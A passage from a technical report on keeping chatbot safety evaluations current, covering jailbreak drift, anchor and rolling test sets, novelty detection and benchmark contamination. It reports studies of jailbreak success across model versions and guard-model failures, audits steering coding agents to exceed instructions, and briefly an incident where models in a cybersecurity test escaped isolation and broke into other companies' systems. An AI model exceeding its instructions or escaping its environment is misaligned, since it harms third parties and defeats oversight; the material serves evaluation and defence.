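Baumann and colleagues warn that the developers in their dataset, SWE-chat, are early adopters. Richards and colleagues argue that SWE-chat also leans towards successful work, because developers have to save the logs along with their code, whereas AgentLogs includes failed sessions. But AgentLogs raises the same question about consent as shared chat links, and it keeps users' GitHub account names. A researcher who needs only the prompts and tool calls should delete those names before starting.

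Neither dataset covers private company projects. SWE-chat links its sessions to saved versions of the code, so a researcher replaying an old session could restore the files the agent was working on. AgentLogs does not collect those versions.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is the closest independent work to OpenAI's agent simulations. Lim and Neo cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through. An auditor model then played the user and the tools, steering each session towards a situation where the agent might exceed its instructions. They tested three models from three developers in three of these situations, for a total of 900 audits.

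Starting from real sessions made the tests more realistic. A judge model compared transcripts with a separate set of real ones and picked the continued sessions as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. It picked the original sessions in 43% and scenarios the auditor had built from scratch in 29%. The figures for the continued and original sessions are based on only ten sessions.

The auditor created the opportunities for misconduct, so the results don't predict how often models would misbehave in production. Nobody has compared them with rates from private production data. The unwanted behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of audits, depending on the situation and the model. A different model did worst in each situation, so a single overall ranking would depend on which situations the researchers chose. Lim and Neo also note that every session began with Claude Code but none of the tested models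 was a Claude model, and a model may behave differently when it continues another model's work.

Outsiders have even less material for agents that do work other than coding. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of how coding agents describe their own work, considered testing its findings outside coding on two other collections, but used neither. One recorded only types of action and screen coordinates, with none of the agent's own words, and the researchers did not process the other in time. An outsider who wants to test an agent that books travel or answers email may therefore have to invent the tasks.

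## Measuring drift and keeping the set current

The operator's curated set and random sample both describe the months when it collected them. Since then, attackers may have found new methods, ordinary users may have started asking for different things, and the operator may have patched its model against attacks it has seen. The operator needs new prompts in the curated set if attack methods have changed, and a new random sample to estimate the model's failure rate if ordinary requests have changed. Patching is the most misleading change, because a patched model scores better on old attacks even if it is just as vulnerable to new ones.

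### How fast attack methods change

In JailbreaksOverTime, Piet and colleagues arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages by date, from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on only the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The jailbreaks that such a detector missed in the operator's logs would probably include many of the new attacks that a curated set most needs.

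The team then let the detector label each week's messages and retrained it on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the detection rate over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, as high as when people labelled every message. In the final month, retraining once a month worked as well as retraining weekly.

The method depends on having enough human-labelled data at the start and on attacks changing gradually. When people had labelled only the first week of messages, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than a detector that was never retrained. It also did badly on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that drew harmful replies. The team's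 check for universality caught 51% and 79%. If the detector labels a new kind of attack as harmless, retraining on that label will reinforce the mistake, so the operator needs a way to find attacks that does not rely on the detector.

Much of the timeline is simulated, because most of its jailbreaks were drawn repeatedly from 76 JailbreakChat prompts, weighted by votes. The team treated the day a prompt's votes peaked as the day it first appeared. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so some attacks that enter the timeline in autumn were probably months old.

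The dataset also covers only universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message, and it does not account for attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who can test prompts against a live detector would probably make it outdated sooner. The study is good evidence that a detector can become outdated within months, but the operator should not expect its own to decline at the same rate.

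Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks in JailbreakHub into 131 families with similar wording and measured how long they circulated. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, with a range of 68 to 280. These durations run from a family's first post to its last, so they don't show how long the jailbreaks worked. Larger families also have more chances of a late post. Several were still active shortly before data collection ended in December 2023, so they may have lasted longer than the figures suggest.

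An operator that refreshed its set every three months would miss many small families while they were circulating. It could also miss attacks by watching the wrong platforms. Jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public platforms. Most jailbreaks in the collection came from Reddit and Discord until September 2023, and more than 75% came from websites from then on.

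More recently, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes updates to a guard model sold by the security company Sangfor. A guard model is a classifier that screens messages to and from a chatbot. Sangfor's staff could update the model for only three or four new threats a month. After the company automated most of the work in April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over. The threats included new subjects, such as requests for help with gambling, and new jailbreak techniques. Both figures partly reflect how many threats Sangfor had the capacity to process, so they are only a rough guide to how many appeared.

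### When the model has changed instead

Shen's team also sent three versions of GPT-3.5 the same jailbreaks combined with the same forbidden questions. The table shows how often each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | Questions without a jailbreak | With jailbreaks from the larger families | With a sample of other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
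| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The prompts were identical, so the fall in November must have come from the model or its safeguards. The model answered the plain questions as often as before, so it had not become more cautious in general. But it refused simple arithmetic when the request came inside one of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that it was reacting to their wording. When the researchers reworded the jailbreaks from the larger families, average success rose again to between 27% and 39%. An operator that tested only the exact old prompts would greatly overestimate the improvement.

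Trends in logs are weaker evidence of a model change. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly stable, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute this to model updates. But they compared replies to different messages, and Shen's team found almost no difference between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 when both received the same messages. The change may have come from GPT-4, which WildChat's users could also choose, or the models may have started using less offensive language without refusing more requests.

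In more recent tests, old attacks generally work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and the attacks succeeded less often overall on models released later. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates that attack developers had published, and suggests that the models those developers tested may have been easier to attack.

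But newer models are not always more resistant. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried many variants of each on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts succeeded. Among OpenAI's models, the success rate fell from 1.9% for GPT-4o to 0.6% for the later GPT-4.5. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 0.9% for Claude Haiku to about 4% for the two Claude 4 models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 that did not carry over to Fable 5.1. Greater ability can also make a model more vulnerable. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks only because they could not follow the complicated instructions.

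Even without patching, attacks selected for defeating one model often fail on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A prompt that worked reliably on one model was less likely to work reliably on another built from a different base model. Gasmi's team found that only 16.9% of its methods for varying an attack had a success rate above 2% in more than one model family.

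### Changes in what ordinary users ask

Williams and colleagues compared how much the failure rates of OpenAI's models varied from week to week within one deployment with how much they changed between successive models. The weekly variation was larger for the median category of failure, but the change between models was larger for the categories that changed most.

Changes in users' requests are only one possible cause of the weekly variation. OpenAI also updated its system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) and other settings during each deployment. Chance also affects the weekly rates. The study used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks in service, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from those conversations, a failure that occurs in 32 of every 100,000 replies, as harassment did for GPT-5, would appear about five times in an average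 week. Chance alone could easily produce one case in one week and nine in another.

The published rates for sexual content show the effect of changing conversations more clearly. On prefixes from GPT-5.1's deployment, the simulated failure rate was 56.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 37.8 for GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's method forecast an improvement. After GPT-5.2's release, the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. When GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own deployment, its simulated rate was 100.3, more than two and a half times its rate on the older prefixes.

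The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI improved its simulation during the study and may have used different versions for the two GPT-5.2 figures. The newer prefixes also contain GPT-5.2's own earlier replies, and a model that has already gone too far in a conversation may be more likely to do so again. To isolate changes in users' requests, an operator can repeat the comparison using only the first message of each conversation.

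Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover a wide range of uses and reduce seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. The operator can therefore draw its random sample from the last few weeks before a release, provided those weeks contain enough conversations. It should avoid periods such as school holidays if they do not resemble the months ahead.

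Outside researchers have to work with much older material. By December 2026, the newest conversations in WildChat-4.8M were 16 months old and those in ShareChat were more than 13 months old. Both lagged live traffic by more than the 6 to 12 months that *sharetrawl* had estimated. JailbreakHub and JailbreaksOverTime both end in 2023.

The *sharetrawl* collection itself is more recent, with about 45% of its dated conversations from 2026. Some of these may be older, since the maintainers use the date they captured the page when they don't know when a conversation took place. The mix of chatbots also changes over time, so a researcher looking for a trend should examine each chatbot separately.

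### An anchor set and a rolling set

If the operator never changes its prompts, its scores stay comparable, but the prompts gradually become less representative of current attacks. Replacing them all would leave it unable to tell whether a new score reflects a different model or different prompts. It therefore needs an anchor set, which stays the same for every model, and a rolling set, which it regularly updates.

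The operator could split its curated set of 1,000 prompts into 300 anchor prompts and 700 rolling ones. The anchor set should cover many families of attack, including some that the current model resists, so that the selection does not favour the next model. The operator should also record which models helped to create or select each prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* includes attacks that their developers optimised against particular models, which could unfairly disadvantage those models. Version 1.1 will check for this before testing a model.

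For its random sample, the operator keeps the original 100,000 prefixes as an anchor and draws a fresh 100,000 before each release. An anchor of 20,000 would save money and expose fewer people's conversations, but it would contain too few failures, only about 12 at a rate of 60 per 100,000.

The anchor set can still shrink when users withdraw their consent. The operator should store each model's result for each prompt, without the text, so it can recalculate old scores after deleting a conversation. An anchor set that every recent model passes is still worth running because it can reveal that a new release has become vulnerable to an old attack.

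### Testing whether new prompts differ from old ones

A simple test for drift is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The operator mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and measures how often it is right on the rest. If the two groups are alike, it should be right about half the time. With 2,000 prompts held back, its accuracy would then usually fall between about 48% and 52%, so 60% would be clear evidence of a difference.

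That difference may have nothing to do with safety. The classifier could be relying on a date, the name of a new model or the habits of one prolific user. The operator should first remove dates and model names, and put all of an account's prompts in either the training data or the held-out data. Someone should then read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as new. If they are mostly about a topic unrelated to safety, such as a football tournament, the operator can leave its curated set unchanged.

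This test compares whole groups. To find individual conversations on unfamiliar subjects, Ming and colleagues use a novelty score. They convert each conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), that represents its meaning, and find the k most similar conversations in the guard model's training data. They set k at 10. The score is the average distance to those conversations:

s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))],

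where the sum covers the k neighbours x′, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To set a threshold, the team scores each training conversation against the others and takes the 99th percentile. The operator could use its old random sample in place of the training data.

The threshold is set so that about 1% of conversations, or 1,000 of the operator's 100,000, would exceed it even if nothing had changed. Ming's team therefore groups the high-scoring conversations by similarity and sends only groups of at least 30 to human reviewers, who decide whether each group reflects a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise.

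A minimum group size of 30 conversations is too high for attacks in a modest sample. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a jailbreak, a sample of 100,000 has about 100, and a new method would have to account for 30% of them to reach the minimum. In a million conversations it would need only 3%, so the operator should search all the conversations it is allowed to use. It should also check how many accounts each group comes from.

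The novelty score is designed to detect new subjects. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so their staff collect the techniques from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic test for new attack methods that uses the target model's internal activity to compare recent attack prompts with each known method. The test raises an alarm only if no single known method explains the last ten prompts in three consecutive checks, so a full decision requires 12 prompts. In the paper's experiments it detected 45.8% of the unseen methods, while a version that used the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. The test assumes that the attacks come from one method at a time, but the operator's logs mix attacks from many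 people, and even a mixture of two known methods can trigger a false alarm. It therefore suits a burst of attacks from one account better than all the operator's traffic.

### When to refresh the sets

The limited evidence on timing supports frequent checks with occasional larger updates. Monthly retraining was enough in JailbreaksOverTime when people had labelled a full month of messages at the start. The larger jailbreak families in JailbreakHub circulated for up to about nine months.

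- **Every month:** run the classifier test and the novelty search, and review newly reported attacks.
- **Every three months:** replace the oldest third of the rolling set, so that no prompt stays longer than about nine months.
- **Within days:** add examples of any new attack or kind of harm that reviewers confirm.
- **Before each release:** draw a new random sample from recent traffic.
- **After adding a tool:** collect new conversations as soon as people start using it.

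The operator should set these thresholds before it sees the new model's results. Otherwise it could replace a prompt because the model fails on it and describe the change as routine maintenance. The operator should also publish the version of the set with each score and keep retired prompts so that it can repeat old comparisons.

### Separating model change from prompt change

Suppose the operator measured 90 harassment failures per 100,000 replies with its old model six months ago and now measures 75 with the new one, an apparent drop of 17%. To find out how much of the drop is due to the model, the operator has both models answer both sets of prefixes. The rates below are invented, and each is based on 100,000 replies.

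| Model | Old prefixes | New prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 120 |
| New model | 60 | 75 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the model. The new model's failure rate is 33% lower on the old prefixes (60 / 90) and 38% lower on the new ones (75 / 120). Comparing the columns shows the effect of the conversations. The new prefixes raise the old model's rate by 33% and the new model's by 25%. The original comparison combines the two effects:

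75/90 = (60/90) × (75/60) = 0.67 × 1.25 = 0.83.

The new model's improvement is larger than the apparent 17%, because conversations became riskier over the same period. If conversations had become safer, the simple comparison would have counted that change as part of the model's improvement.

The second effect is less certain than the first. Allowing for sampling error, the new model's failure rate on the old prefixes is between about 0.5 and 0.9 times the old model's. The new prefixes could multiply the new model's rate by 0.9 to 1.8, so the rise from 60 to 75 may be due to chance. The old model also failed more often on the new prefixes, but this is not independent evidence because both models answered the same prefixes. The operator would need nearly half a million replies for each set of prefixes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 25% rise at the new model's rate.

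All four measurements must use the same system prompt, tools and grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the grader can matter. For one group of attacks, it reports an average success rate of 96.0% when replies were searched for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them. Even a well-validated grader changes over time. OpenAI, for example, had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on its Challenging Prompts after revising its graders. If the operator improves its grader, it should regrade all the stored replies, including the old model's.

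The curated prompts also need several answers each. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports ten answers to each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. With only one answer per prompt, the operator could easily mistake this variation for a difference between models. The operator should also use the same number of attempts in every cell, because Nguyen's team found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

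On the curated set, the same comparison can reveal patching. Suppose these are the shares of attacks that succeed.

| Model | 300 anchor prompts | 700 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 35% |
| New model | 20% | 30% |

On the anchor prompts, the new model appears to have cut successful attacks by two thirds. On the new prompts, the reduction is only a seventh, or five percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The operator may have patched the model against known attacks, or the anchor set may contain too many prompts chosen because they defeated the old model. Contamination could produce the same pattern.

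The operator can reword the anchor prompts and test the new model again. If the model then fails much more often, as GPT-3.5 did, it has probably learned to recognise particular wording. To check for selection, the operator can look separately at the anchor prompts it chose without knowing whether they worked on the old model.

The new prompts may not be neutral either, because attacks logged before a release were written to defeat the old model, which gives the new one an advantage. Attackers start adapting to the new model once it is in service, so the operator should repeat the comparison a month or two after release, using attacks written against the new model, and keep the old model running until then.

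## Checking whether models have already trained on the test

The operator's new model did much better on the old anchor attacks than on new ones, possibly because it had trained on the old ones. Contamination is hard to rule out in log-based tests because many attacks in chat logs are copies of text anyone can find online.

### How logs reach a model

An operator can contaminate its own test by training on the same logs. At OpenAI, the account setting that made a conversation eligible for the deployment simulations also allows the company to train on it. Even if the operator holds out the test conversations, copies of their messages can remain in the training data because different people send the same messages. The operator's logs may contain about 9,500 uses of the seven well-known jailbreaks, and holding out one copy of each would leave nearly all of them in the training data. The operator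 should therefore remove near-copies too, and use each account's conversations for either training or testing.

Published datasets reach models through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a text-predicting model on example prompts and replies so that it behaves like a chatbot. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists every dataset in its training mix, and *Olmo 3* (2025) does the same for a later family of models from the same institute, Ai2. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of building safety into a model at an earlier stage of training, also lists the datasets in its default mix. They include WildGuardMix, the mostly synthetic dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard.

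| Training mixture | WildChat | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 939,344 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, fine-tuning | 83,054 | 41,100 | 38,315 | 2,268,468 |
| Olmo 3 Think, training on preferred replies | 40,701 | 5,616 | 5,338 | 200,000 |
| *Safety Mid-Training*, default mix | – | About 3,300 | – | 10,000 |

Ai2 also used prompts from WildChat-4.8M in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. For *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts and built another fine-tuning mixture, Re-Wild, from the results. Researchers extracted some of WildJailbreak's tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a model trained on WildJailbreak learns indirectly from attacks that LMSYS users tried.

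Ai2 is unusual in publishing these lists. In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public fine-tuning data, according to Lambert and colleagues. An outsider who tests one of those models on WildChat usually cannot find out whether it was trained on WildChat.

Web crawls can pick up the forum posts where an attack originally appeared, so the attack may be in a model's training data even if the operator has never trained on or shared the conversation that contains it.

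A newly written attack can also follow a pattern the model has already learned. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets that included WildJailbreak. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin kept each test dataset entirely out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means about 22 times as many wrong rankings. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some of the datasets contained only malicious prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly from their style alone.

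The effect can be smaller. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, both of which draw on WildChat. After a reviewer objected, the researchers retested the detector on 412 prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. The detector's performance dropped only modestly.

### Five types of contamination

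Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types by what information reaches the model. They argue that keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. Their examples come mostly from tests of ability, but each type has a counterpart in chat logs.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example for the operator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
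| Direct | The test item, in any wording | The landlord conversation enters the fine-tuning data | Hold out the item and its copies |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A crawl collects the forum post that a user pasted into the chat | Trace where each prompt came from |
| Temporal | A later event that settles the answer | News reports reveal whether a rumour in a March 2026 chat was true | Use questions still open at the end of training |
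| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | The model has seen thousands of similar role-play attacks | Change details that shouldn't matter and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | A model with web search finds the prompt in a dataset that labels it a jailbreak | Block access and read the transcripts |

Temporal contamination matters little for a test of whether a model refuses an attack, but it matters more for a test of whether a model invents facts, because a model trained after the event in question can recall what happened.

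Angulo and colleagues define direct contamination as exposure that holding out the test would have prevented. The forum post counts as derivative contamination, even though its text is identical to the test item, because holding out the test would not have prevented the exposure. This definition also makes their main claim partly true by definition. The claim matters in practice only if the other types are common. Derivative contamination is probably common in jailbreak logs, because so many users copy their attacks from public sources.

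Acquired contamination depends on the particular test run, and even blocking the network may not prevent it. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. The taxonomy leaves out evaluation awareness because a model that suspects it is being tested gains no information about the answers from that suspicion.

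The categories are not yet easy to apply. When two outside coders used them on published evaluations, they often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible. Angulo and colleagues have also not yet checked the taxonomy against a broad set of known contamination cases.

### Why the score can rise or fall

Training on a mathematics test's questions and correct answers raises the score, but training on a safety test's prompts can raise or lower it, depending on the replies in the training data. *Safety Mid-Training* pairs its harmful prompts with clear refusals, which should raise a model's score on similar attacks. Raw logs contain the old model's replies, whether or not they were safe. If the old model wrote the tenant a threatening letter, training on that conversation teaches the new model to write one too.

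Lambert and colleagues trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, leaving out parts of the Tülu 3 mixture. The safety score is an average over six tests, and higher is safer.

| Training data | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 |
| Without the safety datasets | 74.7 |

The safety datasets, which included WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, raised the score by about 18 points. WildChat, for which the team generally kept GPT-4's original replies, lowered it by about two points. The team did not test whether compliant replies caused that drop, and some of it may be chance. Before training, the team had removed examples that closely matched its tests, so the 18-point gain probably comes from similar prompts rather than copies of test items.

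Training on logs can also distort a forecast made from a random sample. Suppose the old model produces 90 harassment failures per 100,000 replies and the new one produces 60 on conversations it has never seen. If a third of the sampled prefixes were in the new model's training data with the old replies, and it fails on those at the old rate, the operator will measure 70 (two thirds of 60 plus one third of 90). If the operator had replaced the harmful replies with refusals before training, and the new model learned them perfectly, the operator would measure 40, although the rate on new conversations would still be 60.

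### The guard models that failed on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that guard models may have trained on the public prompts, but accepts that the study cannot prove it.

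Chance does not explain the 57-point drop, which has a margin of error of about eight points even with only 145 new prompts.

However, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guard model gets credit for letting harmless prompts through, so a lenient model scores better on the public group even if it has trained on none of it. The last two columns give estimated results for harmful prompts alone, based on the accuracy Young reports for each model on all harmful and all harmless prompts. These estimates assume that each model allowed the ten harmless new prompts at its usual rate.

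| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B shrinks from 26 points to about three, so most of the original gap came from the harmless prompts. The gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large. Young recommends considering Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B against new attacks because its gap is small, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each group.

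Even the large gaps have explanations other than contamination. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones present their requests as ordinary business or research. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. In one published example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's supplier database. A genuine supplier might ask the same question, so a guard model that lets it through has not clearly made a mistake.

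The paper's counts also conflict. Its list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445, which leaves out 100 harmless prompts on the list. The paper says that all ten models did worse on new prompts, but its table of gaps covers only nine. The accuracy figures fit the smaller total, so these errors probably do not affect the main result for Qwen3Guard. The study is good evidence that results on public prompts can greatly overstate performance on a different kind of attack. It does not show whether the guard models had memorised the public prompts or learned their style, or whether the new ones were simply harder.

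### The checks and what each one misses

An evaluator can start with the cheapest check, a search for shared text, and continue with others if it finds nothing.

#### Text overlap

Lambert and colleagues searched for sequences of eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a test prompt and a training prompt. They counted the two prompts as overlapping if more than half of the test prompt's tokens fell within these shared sequences. If a training dataset overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any test, they dropped the dataset or removed the matching examples. They removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak because of matches with safety tests.

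This check is good at finding long jailbreaks that people copy. If a 300-word jailbreak carries a 15-word payload, about 95% of the text still matches when a user changes the payload. But if only the payload was in the training data, 5% matches and the check finds nothing. The check also misses exact copies of very short messages, such as "Make it more frightening", because they are too short to contain an 8-gram.

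The overlap threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that requiring 20% overlap could produce many false alarms, while requiring 80% could miss real contamination. Overlap also does not prove that a score is inflated. On two tests that seemed heavily contaminated, the model in that study did slightly better on the questions without substantial overlap.

A team can also apply the check and still miss exact copies. Ai2 used the 8-gram method for Olmo 3, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test in the model's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

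#### Paraphrases

An evaluator can find reworded copies by comparing the meanings of texts numerically, as the novelty score does, and having a language model judge the closest pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data. They found training examples equivalent to every problem in one programming test and 76% of the problems in another. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

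The judge in their method missed 30% of one kind of duplicate that people had identified. Lambert's team had also tried comparing prompts by meaning but gave up because this could not reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a different prompt on the same subject. This would be a serious problem with jailbreaks, since many unrelated attacks ask for the same harmful thing.

Spiesberger's team then measured the effect of paraphrases by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. When duplicates made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score.

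These experiments tested reasoning and coding, and refusals may behave differently. But *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on rewritten test examples raised scores even after a similarity filter was applied, and one of its tests covered needless refusals. The operator should not assume that training on half of its curated set leaves the other half uncontaminated.

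Both text checks require access to the training data. The operator can search its own data, but someone testing another company's model usually has to rely on the model's behaviour.

#### Matched fresh prompts

If a model does better on prompts it could have seen than on equally difficult new ones, contamination is a possible cause. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a 2024 safety test and ran 14 models on both versions with the same grader. On a scale from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal, the average score fell by 0.06. Changes for individual models ranged from a rise of 0.03 to a fall of 0.20. Two models scored 1.00 on both versions, but their providers' filters had blocked every new prompt, so their scores on the new version don't measure the models themselves. The new prompts are more realistic, and the paper attributes the average fall to their greater difficulty.

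Suppose the operator takes 300 public jailbreak prompts and has people write 300 fresh ones. Each fresh prompt matches a public one in payload, language and length, and reviewers who have not seen the results judge the two equally difficult. Against the new model, 36 of the public prompts succeed (12%) and 63 of the fresh ones (21%). The gap is nine percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 300 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 300) = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

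The 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 3.0, or about 3 to 15 points. The new model is therefore more vulnerable to fresh prompts like these, but the reviewers may have misjudged how difficult the prompts are.

This calculation treats the 600 prompts as independent. If each group contained only 30 jailbreaks with ten payloads each, and a jailbreak worked either with all its payloads or with none, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero.

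The absence of a gap would not show that the model hadn't trained on the test, either. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates raised scores on both seen and unseen problems, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the training. Fresh prompts need to come from people who have not studied the old set, or the prompts may repeat its patterns.

#### Training cut-off dates

To estimate how much of the gap is due to difficulty, the operator can run the same 600 prompts on a model whose training ended before the public ones appeared. Suppose 90 public prompts (30%) and 102 fresh ones (34%) succeed against this older model. Its four-point gap can't come from training on the public prompts. The new model's gap is five points larger (95% confidence interval about −4.5 to 14.5), so the operator has clear evidence of a gap but not that contamination contributes to it. To have an 80%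 chance of detecting a true difference of five points, the operator would need about 2,200 prompts of each kind.

AIR-BENCH shows why the older model is useful. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, about three months before the original AIR-BENCH prompts came out. Its score still fell by 0.09 on the new version, more than the average, which suggests that the new prompts are harder. The scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 fell by about 0.10 more than Llama's. These two models may have trained on the old prompts, but they may also be more easily misled by realistic ones. A single older model is also a weak basis for comparison.

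Cut-off dates can also be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues point out that developers report them and nobody outside can verify them. Fine-tuning data may be more recent than the stated cut-off. The date of a log-based prompt is uncertain too, because an attack in a 2024 dataset may have been on a forum since early 2023. The operator should date each prompt by the earliest public copy it can find, and assume that the prompt may be older still.

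### Training on known attacks as hardening

A developer may reasonably reply that it is supposed to train on known attacks. If an attack works, someone can use it to cause harm, and it would make no sense to leave a model vulnerable to protect a test. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without the ability the developer claims. Whether training on known attacks spoils a result therefore depends on which ability the developer says the result shows.

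| Claim | If the model trained on the test attacks |
|---|---|
| The model resists these attacks in this wording | Stands |
| It resists the same attacks when reworded | Needs a test with new wording |
| It resists attacks that nobody has published | Needs fresh attacks of different kinds |
| It is safer than a competitor's model | Needs attacks that neither model has seen |
| It will produce 60 harassment failures per 100,000 replies | Needs a random sample from accounts left out of training |

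The claim in the first row is worth making because users copy old jailbreaks for months. But tests of GPT-3.5's November 2023 version suggest that it may describe little more than a model recognizing familiar text.

The finished eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 85.5 on the six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's chatbot of the same size. Lambert and colleagues kept separate unseen tests for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and did not look at the scores on those tests while developing the model. They had no unseen test for safety, so the result doesn't show how much of Tülu 3's advantage on the six tests would remain against unfamiliar attacks.

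The operator can train its model to resist known attacks and still measure its resistance to new ones if it keeps the prompts for each purpose separate. When it trains on an attack from the rolling set, it should keep that prompt only to check that the fix still works, report the result separately, and replace the prompt in the rolling set with an attack from an account whose conversations it has never used for training.

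## Deciding what to publish, what to withhold and what to report

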